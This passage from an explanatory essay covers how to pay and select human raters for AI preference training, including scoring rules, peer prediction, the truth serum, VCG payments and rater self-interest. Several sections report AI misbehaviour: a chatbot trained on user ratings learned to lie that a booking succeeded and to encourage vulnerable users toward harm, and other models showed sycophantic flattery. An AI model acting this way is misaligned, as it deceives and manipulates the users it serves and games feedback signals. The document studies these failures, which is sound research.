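The longer test is much better at catching a rater who reads only half. But it gives a rater who reads 90 percent almost no reason to read the rest, and one who reads 85 percent would still get the bonus about 93 percent of the time. Raters who understand the contract will reduce their effort towards the minimum needed to pass.

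The developer can respond by raising the pass mark. A pass mark close to the desired level of effort means that some raters who reach that level will miss the bonus through bad luck, and raters who dislike risk will want higher pay to accept this. Liu and colleagues measure the resulting cost against an ideal in which the company can see each rater's effort directly. With n gold questions, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to

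$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

Going from 100 gold questions to 400 cuts the shortfall by a little more than half. If raters' effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially as gold questions were added. *How Humans Help LLMs*, by much the same team, finds that pay that rises steadily with the score works better than a single bonus. With that kind of pay, the shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of gold questions, so using four times as many cuts it to a quarter.

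A gold question needs a clear answer and should look like ordinary work. Liu and colleagues find such questions by picking the comparisons for which a reward model's predictions are most certain. On most of the six datasets they examined, the predictions for the most certain tenth of comparisons matched human choices more than 90 percent of the time. They then compared these questions with obvious checks, such as "Please select the first option", in a test with 90 raters. With both kinds of question, raters who got every check right did better on the rest of their work than raters who missed one, but the gap was larger with the questions chosen using the reward model.

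This way of choosing questions has a drawback, because it grades raters against the reward model's scores. If the model has learned to score a confident tone higher, a rater who checks the source and rejects the confident answer will lose the bonus. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts filter the questions, which helps if the experts check the sources too.

### Repeated questions and unpaid users

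Experts could also inspect a sample of each rater's ordinary work. Liu and colleagues calculate in *How Humans Help LLMs* that on three of four datasets this would take roughly 100 to 500 comparisons per rater, because many pairs are so close that careful people disagree. For a rater who makes 1,000 comparisons a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's work, so there may be little advantage over having the experts do the rating themselves.

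A cheaper alternative is to show a rater some comparisons twice. If careful raters repeat their choice 95 percent of the time and careless ones 50 percent, a rater who is careful half the time will match about 72 percent of their earlier choices. The 50 percent figure assumes that careless raters choose at random. A bonus for consistency would also reward a rater who always clicks on the longer answer.

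Chat products can't use either check on their users, who write their own prompts and aren't paid to choose between answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer 70 percent of the time, a user who picks it 60 percent of the time is probably attentive about half the time. The developer can then drop the least attentive users' choices. But a user with a good reason to prefer the weaker model's answers, such as their brevity, would look inattentive.

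### A proper scoring rule

A plain bonus for right answers pays the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded judgement. A developer can instead ask raters for a probability and pay them by a proper scoring rule, under which they expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe.

Suppose a rater reports a probability q that an answer describes its source accurately. An expert later checks, and the rater receives 1 − (x − q)² dollars, where x is 1 if the answer was accurate and 0 if it wasn't. If the rater's real belief is p, the expected payment is

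$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{expected pay} &= 1 - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 \\
&= 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2
\end{aligned}
$$

The rater controls only the last term, which is smallest when q equals p. A rater whose belief is 70 percent earns an average of 79 cents by reporting it honestly and 70 cents by reporting 100 percent.

The rule also gives raters a reason to check their answers. A rater with no idea reports 50 percent and earns 75 cents. If opening the source would make the rater 90 percent sure one way or the other, expected pay rises to 91 cents. The rater will open it if the extra 16 cents is worth the time, so a developer can encourage checking by scaling up the payments. The expert doesn't have to check every answer, as long as raters can't tell which ones the expert will check.

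### Scoring raters against each other

For many questions nobody ever finds the right answer, so raters can't be paid for matching it. The simplest alternative is to pay them when they agree with each other, but this penalizes honest raters who hold a minority view. In the earlier example, raters judge whether an answer reports a trial accurately, and a rater who finds it inaccurate expects 66 percent of the others to call it accurate. If raters earn $1 for matching a randomly chosen peer, that rater expects 34 cents for reporting honestly and 66 cents for going along with the majority.

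Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, removes this penalty. The developer turns each rater's answer into a forecast of what a peer will say, and pays the rater for the forecast's accuracy under a proper scoring rule. In the example, "accurate" becomes a forecast that the peer has a 78 percent chance of saying "accurate", and "inaccurate" becomes a forecast that the peer has a 66 percent chance of saying "accurate". If the other raters are truthful, these forecasts match what each rater believes about the peer, so each rater expects to earn about 1.4 cents more by telling the truth.

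That is a small reward for honesty, and raters can earn more by all giving the same answer regardless of what they are rating. If everyone says "accurate" every time, each forecast of 78 percent comes true and pays 95 cents, whereas honest raters earn an average of 82 cents. Honest raters could therefore learn to stop being honest. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) cites a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings that this problem is unavoidable in the simplest case, where two raters answer one question with two possible answers. Any such scheme that makes honesty worthwhile also has an uninformative pattern of answers that pays more.

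### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction also requires the developer to know in advance how raters' judgements relate to one another. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets this information from the raters. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains, it asks them two questions, one for their own answer and one for a prediction of everyone else's. It pays for answers that are more common than people predicted, which is also how the surprisingly popular rule picks a verdict:

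$$\text{score} = \ln \frac{\text{actual share giving this answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

The average is a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the predictions. Raters also earn a separate score for accurate predictions.

Suppose the answer in the medicine example misreports the trial. Sixty percent of raters call it accurate and 40 percent call it inaccurate, but raters predicted, on average, that only 26 percent would say "inaccurate." A rating of "inaccurate" then scores ln(0.40/0.26), or about 0.42. If the developer pays $1 plus the score in dollars, raters who said "inaccurate" each receive $1.42. The table gives the scores in both cases and the scores raters can expect before they know which case is real.

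| Rater's answer | Score if the AI's answer is accurate | Score if it misreports the trial | Expected by a rater who finds it accurate | Expected by a rater who finds it inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Accurate" | 0.16 | −0.20 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| "Inaccurate" | −0.83 | 0.42 | −0.33 | 0.17 |

Each rater, even one who expects to be outvoted, expects to score best by answering honestly. Raters also no longer gain by agreeing to all give the same answer. If everyone says "accurate" and everyone predicts it, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0, while honest raters average about 0.06. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) restates the general theorem, which requires a large group of raters who start with the same beliefs about how people will answer.

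Real raters don't satisfy these assumptions exactly, but the method has worked on people. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked 133 people which names and terms they recognised from a list of 72, 24 of them invented. In one group, the third of participants with the highest truth-serum scores won $25 each. In the other, the winners were drawn at random. The group paid by score claimed to recognise fewer invented items and about as many real ones, even when participants also earned 10 cents for every item they said they recognised. That group also took longer to answer (7 minutes 23 seconds, against 6 minutes 28 seconds).

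The researchers had told the first group that the scoring rewarded honesty and came from an MIT professor, so trust in that claim may explain part of the effect. But in a later experiment, people who received payments with no explanation also claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the truth serum to training an AI, notes two conditions Prelec identified under which the incentive to answer honestly can still weaken or disappear. If raters already know how opinion divides, they learn nothing about others' views from their own, so an honest answer has no advantage. The advantage also shrinks when people give the same answer for different reasons.

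### Rewarding agreement across several comparisons

Later schemes ask raters only for their choices and use several questions to ensure that raters gain nothing by agreeing without judging the answers. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents one for the pairwise comparisons used in RLHF. Suppose one rater compares answers A and B, a second compares C and B, and a third compares C and A. Two raters match if both pick the first answer listed or both pick the second. The first rater earns a bonus for matching the second rater and pays an equal penalty for matching the third.

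A rater who prefers A has some evidence that A is good and B is poor. That makes it more likely that C beats B, and less likely that C beats A. If those chances are 60 and 40 percent and the bonus and penalty are $1 each, an honest answer earns 20 cents on average and the opposite answer loses 20 cents. Raters who always pick the first answer listed get both the bonus and the penalty every time, so they earn nothing. On real data about people's tastes in sushi and music, honest answers still earned more than false ones, although the data didn't fit the theory's assumptions perfectly.

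Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, collect whole rankings and pay a rater for every pair ordered the same way as a peer. This encourages honesty if the items look equally promising beforehand, because a rater's own view of a pair is then the best guide to a peer's view. Honesty also gives the rater a better chance of reaching any given level of pay, so it remains the best choice for people who dislike risk. Truth-telling is the most profitable shared strategy only if raters can't coordinate on an outside ordering of the items.

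AI answers have such an ordering, because anyone can see which is longest. Suppose all raters in the three-way scheme pick the longer answer, and the lengths are random. When A is longer than B, C is longer than B two times in three and longer than A one time in three. Each rater then earns 33 cents on average without reading anything, compared with 20 cents for honest work in the example above.

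Raters can also take a shortcut by copying a chatbot's answer. Two people who paste the same comparison into the same chatbot will usually agree, so ordinary peer prediction would pay them well. Zhang and colleagues have the developer ask a chatbot too and group the questions by its answer. Within each group, raters earn a bonus when they agree with a peer on the same question and lose the same amount when their answer matches the peer's answer to a different question. Raters who copy the chatbot match their peers equally often on the same question and on different ones, so they earn nothing on average. Careful raters match more often on the same question, because they have noticed things that the chatbot's answer doesn't reflect.

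The method worked best on mixed groups of real labels and simulated cheats. It depends on the developer using a model similar to the one the cheats use, and it catches only simple copying or random answers. Zhang and colleagues write that catching raters who do the work and then decide when to copy may require many checks against known answers. The method could also expose raters who pick the longer answer if the developer sorted questions by length instead.

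### Charging those who steer the model

So far the rater's interest has been in the fee. When a rater cares about the trained model, the developer can instead charge for influence over it. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, named after three economists, each participant pays for the loss that their report causes the others:

$$\text{payment}_i = \text{others' best total without } i \;-\; \text{others' total under the chosen model}$$

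Suppose three departments of a company share one model, which can be cautious or fast. Legal values the cautious version at $70,000, while sales values the fast one at $40,000 and support values it at $20,000. The cautious version wins because $70,000 is more than the combined $60,000 for the fast one. Without legal, the other two departments would have gotten the fast version, so legal pays the $60,000 they lose and comes out $10,000 ahead.

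If sales claimed that the fast version was worth $60,000, that version would win by $80,000 to $70,000. Sales would gain $40,000 but would have to pay the $50,000 that its claim cost the others, which is the difference between legal's $70,000 and support's $20,000. Sales therefore does better by telling the truth, whereas without payments it would gain by exaggerating.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, extend these payments to RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They prove that if the developer maximises total value without payments, groups can nearly always gain by misreporting. With the payments, each group does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. In tests with a small Llama 2 model, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted humour. A group that exaggerated its size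 or preferences got a model it liked better, but its payment rose by more than the benefit.

To calculate the payments, the developer has to train one more model for each group, to see what the other groups would have got without it. Sun and colleagues suggest substitutes that need less computation, such as reusing versions of the model saved during training, but these weaken the guarantee. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024), which has advertisers bid to influence a model's replies, rejects VCG for a similar reason. VCG guarantees honesty only if the developer finds the best possible outcome, which is rarely feasible with language models.

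*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate participants' values from pairwise choices, so participants don't have to state those values in money. The participants are households that agree to shift their electricity use. The most a household can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons it makes, so making four times as many comparisons halves the possible gain. The method assumes that the planner knows each household's rationality parameter.

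VCG payments suit a few firms that will use the model, know roughly what it is worth to them and can pay, but they don't suit hourly raters. A developer can't train an extra model for each of a thousand workers, and few workers would pay to influence a model they may never use. Hourly raters are tempted to skip the reading, and VCG payments don't discourage that. The payments also measure value by what people would pay, so a rich company's mild preference can outweigh something a poor user needs.

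### What payment leaves uncorrected

Paying raters more for correct answers helps only if they can find those answers. Wen and colleagues paid their readers more for correct judgements but gave them only three minutes per passage, and many still approved wrong answers. A developer who wants better verdicts on long passages has to pay for more time as well as for accuracy. If raters can't see the source at all, they will still make honest mistakes however they are paid.

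Payment can also teach raters to predict which answer their employer wants. Someone who loses a bonus for preferring a blunt answer to a polite one will pick the polite one next time, whichever they prefer. This is useful if the developer wants raters to apply a written standard, such as accuracy, but if the developer wants to learn what different people value, the choices will instead reflect the views of whoever wrote the answer key.

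Paying for performance also affects who does the rating. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) warns that rewards for effort may disadvantage contributors with little time, few resources or little familiarity with the task. If those people leave because they rarely earn the bonus, the reward model will learn from a narrower group, even if everyone who remains is careful and honest.

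## Raters who judge sincerely but have a stake in the outcome

A careful and truthful rater can still favor their own interest, like a shopkeeper who sincerely believes in the brand they sell. Paying raters for truthful reports does little about this, because self-interest already influenced the belief when it formed.

### The motorcycle case

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues tested this with a lawsuit in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Autor (2006) describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Two students played the parties to a real dispute from Texas, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew that the other had read them. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. The driver started with $10 and gave up $1 for every $10,000 of the settlement, and every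 five minutes of delay cost each side another 50 cents in legal fees. If they failed to agree, the payment was set by the $30,560 award that a judge had chosen after reading the same material.

Before bargaining, each student wrote down what settlement would be fair from a neutral third party's point of view and guessed the judge's award. A guess within $5,000 earned a $1 bonus, so the students had a reason to be accurate.

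The researchers varied whether the students learned which side they were on before or after reading the case. According to McAdams (1998), who reviewed experiments of this kind, 94 percent of pairs settled when they learned their roles afterward, but only 72 percent did when they learned them beforehand. The two sides differed on what settlement was fair and what the judge would award only when they had known their roles while reading. In a 1993 version of the experiment, the plaintiffs' guesses about the award averaged $14,527 more than the defendants', and the settlements they considered fair averaged $17,709 more.

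People who learned their role late had already formed a view of the evidence by then, but most raters with a stake have it before they see the question. The shopkeeper, for example, owned the shop long before seeing any question about shoes.

The true effect is probably smaller than 22 percentage points. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Learning roles early again reduced settlements, but by much less, and their statistical comparison favoured no effect over an effect like the original. They also found that participants who knew their role gave more weight to the legal arguments on their own side, which accounted for the whole drop in settlements.

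Experience doesn't seem to prevent self-serving judgements of fairness. Stark and Milyavsky cite earlier findings that lawyers and law students make them when they represent a client. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, report the same bias in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

More information can make the bias worse. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, had people negotiate under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides' views of a fair outcome were more biased, and background information about the dispute increased the bias. More information about a case helps a neutral rater, but it also gives a rater with a stake in the outcome more material to read selectively.

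### Users who reward what pleases them

Users of a chat product have a stake in nearly every answer they rate, because they asked the question. When an answer affects only them, their ratings should reflect that interest. But they usually rate an answer immediately, when agreement feels pleasant and before the answer has had any bad effects.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot learns from raters with a stake in the outcome by training a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, it learned to encourage users who described a strong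 wish to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and who approved of encouragement.

The model learned this behavior even when only 2 percent of users rewarded it, and it still gave the others sound advice. To see why, suppose the vulnerable 2 percent approve of encouragement 90 percent of the time and of sound advice 30 percent of the time, while the other users approve of encouragement 20 percent of the time and of sound advice 80 percent of the time.

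| Chatbot's behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 21.4% |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 79.0% |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 80.2% |

The gain from targeting is only 1.2 points, but the ratings include no penalty for it. A chatbot can target users because their messages contain clues about who they are. But it usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge an answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters.

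Williams and colleagues found no reliable fix. Mixing in standard safety data helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and steered users away from booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. The users were simulated, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic, so the experiments show what behavior training on flawed ratings can produce but not how common such ratings are.

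A milder version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT in 2025. On April 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

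User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt "slightly" off. The company had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users, which it later called the wrong decision. Users' preference for agreement had affected both the training and the check on the training. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This has the same aim as collecting ratings after users learn how things turned out.

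Later experiments suggest that users' ratings can fail to reflect very large differences in accuracy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested how often it answered factual questions correctly when a user kept pushing a wrong answer. It was correct 81.9 percent of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6 percent with no special instructions and 8.7 percent when told to agree with the user. In two further studies, 200 people discussed policy questions with one version of the assistant, and 198 used one to improve their emails. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their ratings of the version with no special instructions and the one told to agree didn't differ significantly.

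With about 50 people per version in each study, small differences could have gone unnoticed. The participants weren't answering the factual questions, and those who worked with the accuracy-first version wrote final emails of about the same quality as everyone else's, so participants may have lost little by preferring a more agreeable assistant for these tasks. But a developer choosing by satisfaction alone would have rejected the most accurate version and had no clear reason to avoid the least accurate.

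### People who never rate

An answer can also harm someone outside the conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than humans did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, sycophantic answers made participants less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated those answers higher and were more willing to use the model again. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses online posts by ChatGPT users, a few of whom worried that constant validation makes people feel justified in cutting off relationships, though others valued the support.

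Waiting for the outcome before collecting ratings can account for some harm to users, because a shopper who bought the wrong television can then give a lower rating. It doesn't account for harm to the other person in a quarrel. Suppose a user asks whether to stop speaking to a sister, and the chatbot agrees that the sister is impossible. If this answer benefits the user by 2 points and harms the sister by 5, the total is −3, but the rating reflects only the user's 2. Even if the user knew every relevant fact and waited ten years to rate the answer, the sister's loss would affect the rating only as much as the user cared about it.

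A developer can look for this fault without finding the sister. Naveed and Fain used pairs of stories that describe the same conflict from opposite sides, and counted how often an assistant sided with the storyteller in both, which would mean its judgment depended on who was asking.

### A simple model of a stake

The following model is an illustration of when a developer can measure such a lean. It treats a rater's report as the impartial value plus some weight on the rater's own stake:

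$$r_i = v + w\,s_i$$

Here r_i is rater i's report, v is the impartial value, s_i is the rater's stake, and w is the weight the rater gives that stake, perhaps without noticing. The formula omits random errors because they average out with enough raters.

Suppose raters compare an answer that recommends the shopkeeper's brand with one that reviews several brands. A positive report favours the recommendation. The stake is what the recommendation would earn the rater each month, in hundreds of dollars. Let v be −1 and w be 0.5.

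| Raters | Stake | Report | Share who choose the recommendation (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runners | 0 | −1 | 27% |
| Sellers of the brand | 4 | 1 | 73% |
| Sellers of a rival brand | −2 | −2 | 12% |

A developer who knows the stakes and the choices can calculate v and w. The runners' report gives v directly. Sellers of the brand have a stake of 4 and report 2 points more than the runners, so w is 0.5. The model then predicts a report of −1 − 1 = −2 for the rival sellers, which matches the report they give. The developer could also find v and w without the runners, because the two groups of sellers give two equations, v + 4w = 1 and v − 2w = −2, with one solution.

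Now suppose that every rater sells the brand. The only equation is

$$v + 4w = 1$$

The recommendation could be 1 point better if the sellers have no bias, 1 point worse if w is 0.5, or 3 points worse if w is 1. Ferrara and colleagues' proof about shared biases implies that ratings from a million more sellers would only give the same equation again, so they wouldn't help distinguish these cases.

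Users who rate their own conversations are in a similar position. When a chatbot takes the user's side in a dispute, the rater benefits from the answer, so the ratings alone can't show how much of the approval the answer deserves. The developer needs some raters with a different stake, such as people who read the same conversation but aren't involved in the dispute.

In the lawsuit, the correction also has to assume that both sides lean equally. If we give plaintiffs a stake of 1 and defendants a stake of −1, the $17,709 gap between the settlements they consider fair equals 2w, so each side leans by about $8,855 and the impartial figure is halfway between them. If only the plaintiffs leaned, the defendants' figure would be the impartial one. Kohnz (2006), in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, finds no objective standard of fairness for two bargainers, and so calls a person biased only relative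 to the other party.

### Excluding interested raters

The simplest remedy is to exclude raters who have a stake in the outcome, as courts do with judges. In the table above, dropping both groups of sellers leaves only the runners' report of −1, which is correct, and this doesn't require estimating w.

The rule may have to cover past interests too. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* describes an auditor who persuades a client to keep her firm by arguing that the firm can help the client succeed. She then recalls those arguments more easily when she has to report on whether the client will survive. Similarly, someone who used to sell shoes could still remember the sales pitch better than the complaints.

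The main objection to exclusion is that it removes the people who know most. Cai and Li argue that users are the best experts on answers to their own questions, and a developer who excluded them all would have no user ratings left. The stake model can also discount these raters' knowledge as bias. Suppose wheelchair users with a stake of 4 rate one answer about accessible hotels 3 points above another, while other raters put it 1 point ahead. The model would estimate w at 0.5 and the real lead at 1 point. But if the other raters hadn't noticed that the second answer ignores the width of the bathroom door, the real lead is 3 points and the wheelchair users have no bias.

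A developer can tell these cases apart by pointing out the door to the other raters and asking again. If their rating rises to 3, the gap came from a difference in knowledge. If it stays at 1 even though they understand what a narrow door means for someone in a wheelchair, self-interest is the more likely explanation. In the lawsuit experiments, both sides had read the same pages and neither had special experience of the case, so a difference in knowledge couldn't explain the gap.

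This suggests giving the two groups different jobs, like witnesses and jurors. Wheelchair users would list the facts that matter, and raters with no stake in the outcome would check the list and use it to choose. The wheelchair users could still leave out facts that hurt their case, so the method works better if people with opposing interests also add to the list.

### Written standards and the case against oneself

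A developer can also keep raters who have a stake in the outcome and ask them to judge by a standard, such as which answer would help this runner most. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' role norms rely on such questions. But a sincere shopkeeper already thinks they are answering the question asked.

General appeals to fairness have not worked well. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which people investigated a cheating case for either a university or the accused student. Although told to be fair and objective, they still leaned towards the side they worked for. The students in the motorcycle case also failed to agree on a neutral view, despite the bonus for guessing the judge's award.

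The trouble arises partly because several principles can count as fair. Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree, but otherwise one gets $50 and the other $10. An equal split gives each of them $50. What Kohnz calls "Split the Difference" first gives each person what they would get without a deal, then divides the remaining $40 equally, for totals of $70 and $30. The person with the better alternative can sincerely prefer Split the Difference, while the other can sincerely prefer the equal split.

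A rater's stake has less influence on the judgment when the standard states which principle to apply. A developer could ask raters which answer recommends shoes that match the runner's stated distance, foot width and budget, instead of asking which advice is best. The developer would have to write such a standard for each kind of question, and whoever writes it may also have a stake.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff had found earlier that warning people about the bias had no effect, because people expected it in their opponent but not in themselves. In *Creating Convergence* (1998), they used the motorcycle case and instead asked roughly half of 49 pairs of business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining.

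| Result | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Plaintiff's predicted award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The students also read in the instructions that judges often award plaintiffs less than plaintiffs expect and make defendants pay more than defendants expect. Some students may have adjusted their guesses to fit. But earlier warnings had failed, which makes it more likely that writing the list mattered.

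A rater could do something similar by writing down the best reason against the answer they are about to choose. This would take perhaps a minute per comparison. It might remind the shopkeeper of customers who returned the shoes, but it can't reveal a weakness the shopkeeper has never heard of. The experiment also measured how closely two opponents agreed, which is weaker evidence about whether either got nearer to the truth.

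### Balancing opposed interests

If the developer can't remove a bias from the ratings, including raters with the opposite bias may cancel it out. Babcock and colleagues cite a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a football game between their universities. Each group counted fewer fouls by its own team than the other group did. The average of the two counts would probably have been fairer than either.

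Equal numbers of raters on each side don't always cancel out their stakes. In the shoe example, the scores of one seller of the brand and one rival average (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, although the impartial value is −1. The seller's stake is twice as large, so the panel needs two rivals for each seller, which gives (1 − 2 − 2)/3 = −1. The developer also has to average the scores of the two groups rather than pool their choices. The recommendation would win about 32 percent of the pooled choices, and a reward model trained on them would score it only 0.74 points behind instead of 1.

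Balancing also does not remove interests that both sides share. Sellers of every brand gain if an AI tells runners to replace their shoes after 300 miles instead of 500, and a perfectly balanced panel of shoe sellers would approve of that advice.

In the quarrel between the user and the sister, none of the raters is on the sister's side. A developer could ask some raters to read the conversation as if they were the sister. The lawsuit experiments suggest that people randomly assigned a role will favor that side. This bias is a fault in a judge, but it is useful when representing someone who is absent. Raters assigned the sister's role may still feel the loss less strongly than she would, so the two sides might not balance.

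### Choosing without knowing one's position

Raters can also judge before they know which side they are on, as in the version of the lawsuit where 94 percent of pairs settled. The philosopher John Rawls called this a veil of ignorance, and Harsanyi's equal chance of being anyone has the same purpose. A rater could read the quarrel without knowing whether they would be the user or the sister. The flattering answer would then be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−5) = −1.5 points to them, so they would reject it.

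Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, tested the idea in seven experiments with 6,261 people. Some participants first considered what they would want if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be, then judged an ordinary version of the same problem. They chose the option that did the most good overall more often than participants who skipped the first step, in medical dilemmas, rules for self-driving cars and real donations to charity. Most of these problems gave participants no personal stake, so the results are stronger evidence that the exercise changes moral judgement than that it corrects for self-interest.

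*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) is closer to the question of how to train an AI. In five studies, 2,508 participants chose a rule for an AI assistant that would help a group, for example in a game about harvesting trees. Some players had fields with many trees and others had few, and the assistant could either raise the group's total harvest or help the worst-off players. People who didn't yet know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than people who did. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them.

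One set of experiments moved people towards choosing the greatest total good, and the other towards helping the worst-off. The experiments posed different problems, so the results don't conflict, but they suggest that hiding people's positions from them doesn't determine which impartial standard they will use.

The veil works best when a stake comes from a role in the case, because a developer can withhold the role until the rater has judged. The shopkeeper already knows they have a shop, so the developer can't withhold that stake. A developer could replace the brand names in both answers with letters to hide which answer would bring in customers. But the shopkeeper might still recognise the shoe from its description, and if they didn't, they couldn't point out that its sole wears through in three months.
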